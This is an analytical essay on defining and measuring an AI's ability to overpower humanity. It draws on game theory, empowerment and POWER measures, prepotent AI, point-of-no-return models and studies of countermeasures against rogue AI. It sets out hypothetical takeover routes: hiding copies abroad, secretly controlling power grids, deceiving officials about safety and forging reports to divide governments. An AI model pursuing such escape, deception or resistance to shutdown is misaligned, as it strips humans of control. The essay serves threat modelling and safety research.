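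The strict definition corresponds to p = 1. A real AI is unlikely to reach this, since hardware fails and plans go wrong for reasons unrelated to the opposition. Anyone applying the definition to actual systems will probably have to pick a threshold below 1.

An AI's level is the probability of winning that it can guarantee against the best available defence, which is different from the probability of an existential catastrophe. If an AI has v = 0.1 and there is a 1 in 20 chance that it would ever try to take over, the chance that it tries and succeeds is 1 in 200, assuming that both sides play as well as possible. People may play worse than that. If they always cut the network out of habit, an AI that had noticed would choose plan B and win every time, though its level in the simultaneous game is still 0.5. A low level is therefore not much comfort if people are unlikely to find the best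 defence.

The choice of p depends on how much risk people are prepared to accept and who gets to accept it for everyone else, not on the mathematics. A developer has an incentive to prefer a high threshold, because fewer of its products would then count as existential dangers. It also gets most of the profit if things go well, while everyone shares the loss if they don't. This seems a good reason not to let developers set p.

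If the threshold p were very low, say one in a billion, it would be hard to rule out almost any computer with an internet connection, and the definition would no longer separate a hiring tool from an AI that controls the world's power grids. But a threshold that looks cautious for one system may not be cautious for many. If a hundred AIs make independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So whoever sets p needs some idea of how many such systems there will be.

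### When neither side knows the game

This section has so far assumed that both sides know which defences stop which plans. In reality they may not, and then "there is a plan" becomes ambiguous. Suppose a six-digit code gives permanent control of all the world's weapons, nobody can change it, and a machine gets one guess. Typing the correct code is a plan that works whatever people do, so under the formula any machine with access to the keypad can overpower humanity, even one that picks digits at random.

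That can't be right, so a plan should count only if the AI could choose it using information it has or could get. A machine that knows nothing about the code has a one in a million chance of guessing it, so its level is one in a million. If it can trick an official into revealing the code, its level may be close to 1. On this reading, the ability includes finding things out.

Human plans need the same restriction. For the definition to be useful, "whatever humanity does" has to cover only plans that people could discover and carry out in time, because the mere existence of a winning defence doesn't protect anyone. Perhaps cutting the power would stop the AI, but nobody has realised this. Or people may know that exactly one of a hundred measures would work, without knowing which, and have time to try only one. If they choose at random, they have a 99% chance of failing.

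Uncertainty also makes the calculation harder. When all the players can see the state of the game, Alur and colleagues can check who can enforce which outcomes in time proportional to the size of the game and the length of the formula. But the game may be enormous, because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the length of its description. When players have only partial information about the state, the problem is generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, though Alur and colleagues find a special case that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

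An outside observer may also be unsure about the game. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that people can cut the power would say that v is either 0.5 or 0, and might report the average, 0.25. But v is not 0.25 in either case. The average reflects both the AI's ability and the observer's uncertainty, so an engineer could change it by checking the power switch, without changing the AI or the defences.

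### Measuring power by counting options

Researchers have also proposed ways to measure an agent's power without first naming an outcome it might force. Most of these measure power-to.

The oldest of them is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their informal description, "how much control or influence" an agent has, and gives their formula. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a sequence of the agent's actions and what it observes afterwards. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. If actions have predictable effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can produce and tell apart, so an agent with eight such results has 3 bits. Noise reduces an agent's empowerment, and so does being unable to perceive its effects.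 *Empowerment* (2013) explains that this is because the measure combines an agent's influence on the world with its ability to perceive that influence.

Empowerment doesn't depend on what the results are. A drawing program that can produce a million different pictures has about 20 bits of empowerment, while a machine that can only kill everyone or do nothing has 1 bit, even if nobody could stop it.

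Empowerment can also be misleading in the data centre example. Suppose the AI observes only whether it has taken over the world. If people are certain to cut the network, it has 1 bit of empowerment, because its choice of plan decides the result. If they toss a coin, its empowerment is zero even though it has a 50% chance of taking over the world, because that chance is the same whichever plan it picks. Part of the problem is that the measure was designed for a single agent, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that it does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

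*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines a measure called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do from its current position, on average across many possible goals, if it pursued each one perfectly. For example, an agent might have to choose one room and stay there, with each room worth a random amount between 0 and 1. If it can reach only one room, it gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0.75 if it can reach three and picks the best. This fits the paper's general result that states with more options have more POWER, which gives the instrumental convergence thesis some mathematical support.

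The model behind POWER has a single decision-maker, and people appear in it only as part of the environment. If people always cut the network, or always replace the staff, the AI can bring about either success or failure, so it does well whichever outcome a random goal favours. Because the defence is fixed in advance, POWER is calculated as if the AI knew the defence when choosing its plan. POWER can therefore be high even though no single plan works against both defences.

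### Measuring the power people have left

Some recent work turns the question around and measures the power of humans who live alongside an AI. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want AI systems to pursue human power as an objective, so they need a number for it. Their measure is essentially the effective number of goals that a person could achieve, in bits:

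W = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals g, of V(g)^ζ

Here V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they pursued it, given their knowledge, their limited rationality and how others behave. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each leading to one of two different goals, can pursue any of four goals with a 50% chance of success. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, so this person has 0 bits.

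In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive much of a similar formula from axioms and combine different people's power, giving extra weight to those with the least. With one setting of their formula, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2, but if one has 5 bits and the other has 1, their combined power is only about 0.9. A model that treats humanity as one player can't represent this difference because it leaves out how power is divided among people.

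Counting the goals a person can achieve and counting their bits of influence can give very different measures of their power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that chooses between two ways of responding to a person over three steps. In the first, the person has a board of seven switches and can flip one or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the robot blocks all four of the person's possible goals. In the second, the switches are frozen and the person can achieve any of the four goals with certainty, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A robot that tried to maximise human empowerment would choose the first, leaving the person unable to achieve any of their goals.

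That example was designed to make empowerment fail, so the paper also reports a test on 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. The states were ranked by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with the person's ability to achieve goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rankings differed a good deal even though every possible result in these environments was one of the person's goals, so none of the person's influence was useless, unlike their influence over the switches.

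Heitzig and Potham's measure comes closer than empowerment to what people care about, but it doesn't show whether an AI could overpower them. In the 2025 version, people plan cautiously, as if the robot will take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. This gives the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons properly. But Heitzig and Potham use this worst case only to predict how people will behave. They then score people's power using what the robot will actually do, whereas a calculation of what people could achieve against a hostile AI would assume the worst case there too. If an AI that nobody could stop were helping everyone achieve whatever they want, people would score very highly for as long as its policy stayed the same, even though the AI could take that power away.

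## What it means that humanity cannot stop it

An AI can force an outcome if it can bring that outcome about whatever humanity does. But people rarely do everything they could, so an AI might overcome the resistance people would actually offer and still lose to a united effort. Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI requires that even a united effort could not stop the AI.

### Prepotent AI

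Deploying a prepotent AI would transform the Earth at least as much as humans have so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse this, even if all its members suddenly agreed that they should. Critch and Krueger use "AI" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate, so thousands of separately owned systems could be prepotent together even if none is prepotent alone.

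Changing the nature of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it. Suppose an AI is covering the land with factories and people persuade it to build on the deserts first. They have influenced where it builds first, but it is still covering the land with factories. Without this rule, an AI that ever granted a request might count as stoppable.

The rule also makes prepotence different from the ability to overpower humanity. Suppose nobody can stop an AI's factories from spreading, but people can decide what the factories make. If the AI is trying to produce weapons and people can make it produce medicines instead, it is prepotent but isn't imposing its will, although it would be if its goal were expansion itself. Prepotence doesn't require a will, since a program that copied itself aimlessly across the world's computers and factories could qualify. It does require that deploying the AI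 would transform the world, so an AI that could take over but never would might be able to overpower humanity without being prepotent.

One of the three capacities that Critch and Krueger think might be enough for prepotence is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the world's top scientists and engineers combined. An AI with this ability might build other systems that are prepotent, or it might expand its own scientific activity until people could no longer contend with it, much as other animals can't contend with human industry. Another is social acumen, the capacity to manipulate whole nations. Their example is the Holocaust, which they attribute in large part to the words of one man during a time of geopolitical unrest.

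That example fits badly with the condition about unanimous agreement. Hitler depended on people who believed him or went along with him, and he could not have continued if everyone had agreed to stop him. Similarly, an AI that relies on persuasion can be prepotent only if the agreement comes too late, because nations have already handed over their weapons and factories, or doesn't last, because the AI changes people's minds again. The condition therefore makes most sense if the AI is allowed to respond to the agreement as it would to any other human action.

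Even if all eight billion people agreed that they wanted an AI gone, they might not know how to get rid of it. For example, they might not know where its copies are.

### From transformative to unsurvivable

Prepotent AI is the middle of three nested classes. The widest is transformative AI, a term from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that roughly corresponds to the condition about the size of the AI's effects. Prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop. The narrowest class is unsurvivable AI, whose deployment would create conditions the human species can't survive. Critch and Krueger also call this "misaligned prepotent AI", which sets a low standard for alignment, because an AI that kept the human species alive in cages would count as aligned.

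An AI can move into a narrower class after its release. Critch and Krueger count the moment when a running AI becomes prepotent as a deployment event, because people lose control from then on much as if the AI had been prepotent from the start. The classes are nested, so an AI can't become prepotent before it is transformative, or unsurvivable before it is prepotent. Once a transformative AI is in use, a huge change is coming, but people may be able to stop or reverse it. Once the AI is prepotent, they can at most steer the change, and once it is unsurvivable, they can no longer prevent their own extinction.

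An AI might cross one of these lines without anyone intending it. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, Group A deploys a powerful AI to manage an online system for developing machine-learning software. The AI isn't prepotent, because it lacks a key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm, which Group A's AI finds and uses to acquire the missing ability. The AI is now prepotent, though neither group built a prepotent AI by itself. A safety assessment of Group A's AI from the week before could have been accurate when it was made, but it would now be out of date.

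Critch and Krueger also mention "extinctive" AI, a category between prepotent and unsurvivable. It leads to a human extinction that people could have prevented at every point along the way. For example, people might be unable to stop an AI's factories from spreading but able to steer them away from processes that poison the air. Governments might then argue about who should pay for this until everyone is dead. Critch and Krueger describe such extinctions as somehow willful and mostly set them aside, partly because they suspect that prepotent AI would be unsurvivable by default. But "willful" is a strange word for this example, since none of the governments wanted anyone to die.

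### Two states that both wait

People can fail in the same way with an AI that isn't prepotent. Suppose an AI runs on data centres in two states, North and South. The AI is gone if both states shut down their data centres in the same month, but if only one does, it keeps running in the other. Each state earns 10 points a month from the AI, or 15 if the other has shut down and lost its customers.

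Each month the AI keeps running, it has a 1.2% chance of finding a way to survive without either state's data centres, after which nobody can stop it. Each government counts this as a loss of 1,000 points, so a month of risk is an expected loss of 12 points. The table gives each state's expected result for one month, with North's first.

| | South shuts down | South waits |
|---|---|---|
| North shuts down | 0, 0 | −12, +3 |
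| North waits | +3, −12 | −2, −2 |

If South shuts down, North gets 3 points by waiting and 0 by shutting down. If South waits, North loses 2 points by waiting and 12 by shutting down alone. North therefore does better by waiting in either case, and so does South. They both wait and lose 2 points each, although both could have had 0 by shutting down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes arms races, such as the one over nuclear weapons, in the same terms. If both states keep waiting for five years, the chance that the AI escapes is 1 − 0.988⁶⁰, or about 52%.

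Throughout that time, humanity could stop the AI within a month if everyone in both states agreed to. The AI therefore isn't prepotent under Critch and Krueger's condition until it escapes, and it isn't yet an existential danger under the overpowering definition.

The example depends on how seriously the governments take the danger. If each counted an escape as a loss of 100,000 points, a month of risk would count as a loss of 1,200 points, and a state that expected the other to shut down would want to shut down too. It still wouldn't want to shut down alone, but even a 1% chance that the other would join in would make shutting down worthwhile. Governments that fully believed in the danger would hardly need to trust each other, so the trap is strongest for governments that doubt the danger or don't much care what happens after they leave office.

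A treaty would also help. Suppose it fines a state 4 points for keeping the AI running after the other has shut down. Doing so would then give that state −1 instead of +3, so each state would do better to comply if it expected the other to.

### What humanity could do and what it would do

That treaty might save the world without changing anything about the AI. This is one reason to judge humanity by what it could do. If an AI counted as unstoppable whenever people would in fact fail to stop it, an election result or a fine could change whether it was an existential danger. An engineer could not find out whether it was one by testing it in a laboratory.

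Judging humanity by what it would do also counts too many things as unstoppable. People could stop burning coal and so far have not, but it would be odd to conclude that coal-fired power stations can overpower humanity. In practice, officials who hear that an AI is unstoppable because nobody will stop it also have less reason to try. Critch and Krueger say that the most useful pessimism prevents its own predictions from coming true, but this pessimism might make its predictions more likely to come true.

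On the other hand, people in North and South are just as badly off as if there had been no off switch. It also isn't clear that "humanity, if united" refers to anything real. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity, unlike a company or an army, has no defined center of authority and no explicit objectives.

History offers mixed evidence on whether people can coordinate. As evidence that they can, Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty banning CFC chemicals, and the internet's technical standards, which a community with no formal hierarchy worked out by rough consensus. As evidence that they may not, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing traders' algorithms caused, and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun. The Montreal Protocol is probably the most encouraging example, but countries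 signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer. If North and South took that long, the AI would have an 87% chance of escaping first.

It seems best to define the danger by what people could do to stop the AI, and to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from what they would do. The one exception should be when the AI itself keeps North and South apart, for instance by forging intelligence reports that each is about to cheat. Their failure to unite should then count as part of the AI's ability. If they would have quarrelled anyway, their quarrel affects how likely a catastrophe is but not what the AI can do. In practice it may be hard to tell whether the AI caused the quarrel.

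### Which humans, with what tools, and how fast

Even with that settled, the claim that humanity can't stop an AI is incomplete. It must also specify:

- which humans are resisting
- what tools they have, and whether these include other AIs
- how much time they have
- what cost they can bear

The people who first have to respond to such an AI may be a small group. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A real committee like this could command one country's resources at most, so its failure would show that the United States couldn't stop the AI by itself, not that humanity couldn't.

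Tools matter because an AI that could easily defeat people armed with today's software might lose to people who have an AI of their own. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers two such tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto any computer the rogue AI might use and take up that computer's processing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered devices.

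Vermeer finds these tools more promising than the alternatives but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI would have to be strong enough to beat the rogue AI and still stay under human control, which may be impossible. An AI should therefore count as one of humanity's tools only while people can direct it, because if they lose control of it after it wins, they face another AI that can overpower them.

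People can fail to stop an AI because they act too late, even when they have the right tools. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so people could lose much of the available time deciding whether there is an emergency.

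### What stopping a rogue AI might cost

Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread or was about to spread around the world. Besides using AI tools, the options are to damage electronics everywhere with nuclear explosions or to shut down the internet. These options give some idea of the harm that stopping such an AI might cause.

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and large computing facilities might be similarly protected. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would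 take about 150 of them. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the electromagnetic pulses could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting. An AI with shielded robots or backups might suffer less damage than its opponents.

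An internet shutdown would be less destructive but might not work. The United States could try to disable the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters on US territory. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But while people need the names, a clever AI might be able to use the numerical addresses directly.

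The government could also try to make the large networks that form the internet's backbone stop directing traffic, but most of these are probably outside the United States. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links. Any successful shutdown would disrupt banks, emergency services and armed forces. It would only contain the AI, which people would then have to find and delete without the internet.

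Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not offer an effective solution. The analysis is exploratory rather than a test, leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, and assumes an AI that can already survive without human maintainers. So it doesn't show that humanity as a whole would fail, and Vermeer thinks that planning with other countries before a crisis could make better options available. But it gives reason to worry that the measures left at a late stage would hurt people more than they hurt the AI.

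Some defences would do so much harm that they should not count as ways to stop the AI. If the only way to destroy it were to make the planet uninhabitable, humanity could not stop it in any useful sense. One option is to exclude defences that would themselves be existential catastrophes and count all the others. But under that rule, an AI that people could stop only by letting a billion people die would not be an existential danger, as long as humanity could recover from the loss. Governments might well refuse to use such a defence, and the AI would then win although people could have stopped it. An estimate of the risk would have to include the chance that governments refuse.

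### What people need in order to stop an AI

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals wouldn't come about anyway. People don't control the sunrise, for example, because it happens whatever they do. Since this definition concerns what people can do rather than what the AI can do, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. But the paper's four requirements for being in control also suggest how people might fail to stop an AI.

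The most basic requirement for stopping an AI is the ability to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament can't do this, even if all its members are healthy. If the world's governments could never agree to shut an AI down, it might keep running indefinitely without having to defend itself. They might also agree on a goal and then stick to it for too long. For example, they could keep trying to make the AI safer after that had become hopeless, and give up only when it was too late to shut it down.

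People also need a working control loop, in which they repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. Any of these steps can fail. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but it failed to classify her accurately or predict her path. People watching an AI could similarly mistake a surge in network traffic for routine maintenance when the AI was copying itself abroad. They could also understand what was happening but act too slowly, as Wiener feared, or send the shutdown order through a network that the AI controlled.

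The requirement that Chin and colleagues call requisite variety comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. To keep control, a system needs enough different responses, and enough capacity, to handle whatever its surroundings do to it. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, and a missile defence that can shoot down any one missile may fail against a thousand at once. Similarly, an AI could become unstoppable even if people could easily delete a single copy, because it might make copies faster than they could delete them.

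Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do, its intrinsic variety, from what it will do, its effective variety. For example, in 2014 the Swiss air force had planes but operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on France and Italy. Chin and colleagues say that control depends on effective variety, so their account is closer to judging humanity by what it would do. They would presumably say that North and South had lost control of the AI well before it escaped.

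Finally, the parts of the system have to pursue goals that fit the goal of the whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery driver who steals the parcels. The driver is in full control of the truck, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. Similarly, a government could order the shutdown of an AI and find that the engineers responsible were secretly in the AI's pay. The shutdown could also fail without any disloyalty, if one ministry cut the power to a data centre while another sent emergency generators because hospitals relied on its computers.

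Rules that keep the parts aligned usually also limit what they can do. Chin and colleagues use the example of delivery companies, which rarely give their drivers unlimited discretion even though it might make them more flexible. The same problem is much more dangerous with the hunter/killer AI. Strict limits might leave it too weak to catch the rogue AI, but without them people might not be able to stop it.

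This account is limited when the thing to be controlled is an opponent. Ashby's disturbances are things like cold weather, which doesn't target the weakest part of a heating system, whereas an AI might target the weakest part of humanity's defences. It could leave the missile defences alone and concentrate on keeping a committee deadlocked if that were easier. Chin and colleagues leave most of the analysis of situations in which others react to one's actions for future work.

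Unanimous human agreement would fix some of these failures by giving people a common goal and stopping engineers from taking bribes. It would not help anyone find hidden copies, delete a million of them at once, or control a hunter/killer AI that had stopped obeying orders. A prepotent AI must therefore be able to beat people even when they all want to stop it. An AI might not need this ability if people disagreed about stopping it, because it could wait while they argued.

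## What makes the loss irreversible

The overpowering definition requires that humanity can neither prevent the result nor undo it. This excludes an AI that defeats everyone who resists it this year but might still lose to their grandchildren. However, "irreversible" can describe harm that nobody can undo, control that people can't regain, or a future that nobody can change, and these don't always occur together.

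If a hospital's AI gives a patient a fatal dose, the death is irreversible, but people are still in control because the hospital can switch the AI off. Suppose instead that an AI keeps humanity in comfortable captivity and redesigns the cities every ten years. Nobody has died, and the future is still open because the AI can change its plans, but people can't regain control.

The overpowering definition requires only that people lose control and can't regain it themselves, so an AI that holds humanity captive qualifies even if it could free its captives. If it did free them, the loss would have been temporary, but the AI would still have had the ability to make it permanent.

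The philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that if a society counts as "locked in" only when nobody can change it, the term leaves out societies whose rulers could change them but never will. He regards these as some of the central cases.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which no human action can prevent or undo the loss of control. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the idea to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He thought people planning careers in AI safety should ask when it would become too late to prevent an AI takeover, rather than when the takeover might happen. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and competitors will soon release their own AIs, leaving no time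 to talk them out of it. The AIs might need years to conquer the world, but he thinks "it's already game over". In his other examples, AI makes so much money that politicians won't slow it down, or AI persuasion tools leave governments unable to take the danger seriously.

Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. That day could come before the point of no return in the overpowering definition, because it depends on what a small group of worried people can achieve. In all three of his examples, humanity might still be able to stop the AI if everyone agreed to. His definition suits someone deciding whether to spend six years on a doctorate, but it works less well for classifying an AI by what humanity could do to stop it.

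Two months later, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argued that AI could bring about a point of no return years before it noticeably sped up the world economy. To speed up the economy, AI might have to do many jobs more cheaply than people, and companies might have to spend years building robots and factories. But a single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run might be able to become the power behind a political faction. It might not need that much influence. If its developers' method for making it safe had failed, the AI would only have to convince officials that the method had worked. Many respected people would probably be saying so already, and the AI could support them.

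Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He suggests that non-Western peoples had passed a point of no return by 1700, because they could do little to stop Western culture from dominating the world. He also warns against relying heavily on the analogy. Most of the colonies later became independent, so their peoples' loss of self-government was not permanent, which shows how easily someone could declare a point of no return too early.

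### A model with five states

The point of no return is easy to find in a small enough model. In this one, an AI can move through the five states below, at most one step a year. Each year people act first and the AI responds.

| State | What people can do | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Keep the AI there or release it | Nothing |
| Released | Recall the AI to the laboratory | Hide copies of itself abroad, unless people recall it |
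| Hidden copies | Delete some of the copies, but never all of them | Gain secret control of power grids and arms factories |
| Secret control | Resist, but only with equipment the AI can disable | Seize power openly |
| Open rule | Resist, but without success | Stay in power |

The calculation works backwards from open rule, where people have lost control for good. It first marks open rule, then marks every state from which the AI can force a move into a marked state, whatever people do. It repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark.

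The first round adds "secret control" to the marked set, because the AI can seize power from there and nobody can prevent it. The second round adds "hidden copies", because people can't delete all the copies, so the AI can always reach "secret control". "Released" stays unmarked because people can recall the AI before it copies itself, and "laboratory" stays unmarked because the AI can't leave unless people let it out. A third round adds nothing, so the calculation stops. Computer scientists check formulas in alternating-time temporal logic by repeating much the same step.

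The loss therefore becomes irreversible when the AI's copies go from released to hidden. The AI needs another two years before it can rule openly, and it may keep the power on and hurt nobody during that time, so anyone who waited for visible harm before acting would be two years too late.

The result depends on what people can do. If they had a tool that found and deleted every copy, hidden copies would no longer be in the marked set, and the point of no return would come a year later. If they didn't have the tool yet but could invent it in time, the table's claim that they could never delete all the copies would be wrong.

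The boundary is unlikely to be this sharp in practice. Suppose people in the hidden copies state have a 10% chance of finding every copy before the AI gains secret control, and that they will keep the AI in the laboratory if they succeed. The AI can then no longer guarantee that it will reach open rule, but it can still guarantee a 90% chance of doing so. If the threshold for overpowering is 90%, the point of no return is still the move to hidden copies, but if the threshold is 95%, it comes a year later, at the move to secret control. Kokotajlo also expects that people would probably lose their influence gradually rather than on a single day.

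The calculation also assumes that people can never escape open rule. If they could overthrow the AI, open rule would not belong in the marked set, and the model would have no point of no return. So the model can show how early people become trapped, but not whether they could eventually escape.

### Why lasting is not the same as permanent

Suppose people who have lost control have a 1% chance of regaining it each year. The chance that they are still without control is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 years, and about 0.004% after 1,000 years. If an AI ruled for 300 years, some people would live their whole lives without being free, but humanity would almost certainly recover eventually as long as the yearly chance stayed at 1%.

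Now suppose the chance of recovery is one half in the first century and halves in every century after that. The probability that people never recover is:

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.29

These people are almost as likely to regain control in the first century as people with a 1% chance each year, whose chance over that century is 63%. But if they still lack control after three centuries, they have only about a 12% chance of ever regaining it.

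The chance of recovering control in each century also has to shrink fast enough. If it were 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the probability of still being without control after n centuries would be 1/(n + 1), which is 10% after nine centuries and 1% after 99, and falls towards zero. If recovery is never certain in any one century, people have some chance of never recovering only if the chances for all the centuries add up to a finite number. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on is 1, whereas 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

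MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" describes how a ruler might reduce the chance of losing power over time. A world government that is very likely to last ten years uses them to make itself very likely to last another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Suppose "very likely" means 90% each time. After ten rounds, 10,230 years have passed and the government has a 35% chance of having lasted throughout. It will almost certainly fall eventually, because its chance of falling is the same in every round. If that chance instead halves each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. A ruler who wants permanent power therefore has to keep reducing the chance of falling from one round to the next.

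People don't have forever to recover, though. Forethought's essay assumes that the Earth will be habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If people had a one-in-a-billion chance of recovery every year, they would have about a 61% chance of still being without control after 500 million years. So a loss could also be permanent in practice if the chance of recovery were tiny from the start. Extinction presumably makes that chance zero at once. If people survive, anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain what keeps the chance so low.

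### What could make recovery less likely

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists some of the ways that the existence of other countries helps when a state is badly run. Another country may overtake or invade it, some of its people can emigrate, technology may reach it from abroad, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would work in a bad "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence or supremacy. Bostrom thinks one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge.

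Humans could keep control under a singleton, since a democratic world republic could be one. Several AIs could also keep people out of power without forming a singleton, by dividing the world between them and agreeing to exclude people. But a single ruling AI would have removed the rivals that might otherwise have helped people resist.

A related idea is value lock-in. MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could have ended up with many different values before a certain time, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. People could also lock in their own values, which later generations would then find very hard to change even though no AI had overpowered anyone.

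MacAskill describes how a dominant government might make its rule permanent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can. The government would write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal was to enforce it, and give that AGI command of the army and police. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working AGIs learned and changed, the original could periodically check that they still had the right goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. An AI that had taken power for itself could presumably use the same method on its own copies and successors.

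Such an AI wouldn't have to age or die either. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan says succession is the key to how long totalitarian states last. Such states have to expose possible future leaders to demoralising influences from abroad to avoid falling dangerously far behind freer countries. Caplan therefore sees danger in any technology that helps with succession and in movement towards world government. A single immortal AI would need no successor and would have no freer countries to keep up with.

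People could also lose the skills they would need if they regained control, such as running power stations, writing software and commanding soldiers. If an AI did all this work, everyone who had ever done it would be dead within a lifetime. Their grandchildren could study old books and machines if the AI let them, and people did once work all of this out without a teacher. But each generation would probably start further behind, even if the AI did nothing hostile.

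Humans might even stop wanting control. MacAskill expects that a dictator with AGI could design a population that endorses the regime. The regime would not need surveillance if it knew nobody would ever rebel. Most of these citizens would probably be AIs, but he thinks sufficiently advanced technology would probably let people choose the preferences of human children too. If an AI chose those preferences, the chance of a rebellion could fall to almost nothing in one generation.

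### Whether a ruling AI would fall

Every past tyranny has ended or changed. Hitler's lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union about 70. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes ended either because foreign armies defeated them, as in the Second World War, or because new leaders made them less totalitarian. If that is right, their history is weak evidence that rule by an AI would end, since the AI might have no foreign enemies and no need for new leaders. Ancient Egypt is a weak example of a lasting tyranny. A reader who commented on Caplan's Econlib post (2005) offered it as a state that lasted for thousands of years with little outside pressure to change, but it went through many dynasties and several foreign conquests in that time, and it is a stretch to call it totalitarian.

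MacAskill responds to the historical record of fallen rulers by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. The comparison may not hold. His better argument is that rulers have fallen for specific reasons, such as death, rebellion, foreign competition and new technology, and that AI could remove all of them. New technology would stop threatening the people or AIs in charge if society eventually discovered nearly everything there was to discover, but this is much more speculative than the claim that an AI would not die of old age.

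In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would do much to lock in values. Until recently, he notes, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete constantly. Firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, yet it "consistently rots", and Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that AGIs would be different. He concludes that MacAskill's argument requires one power with stable values to take over everything. The only scenario that seems to him remotely capable of producing this is one where a single AI very quickly becomes far more capable than everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

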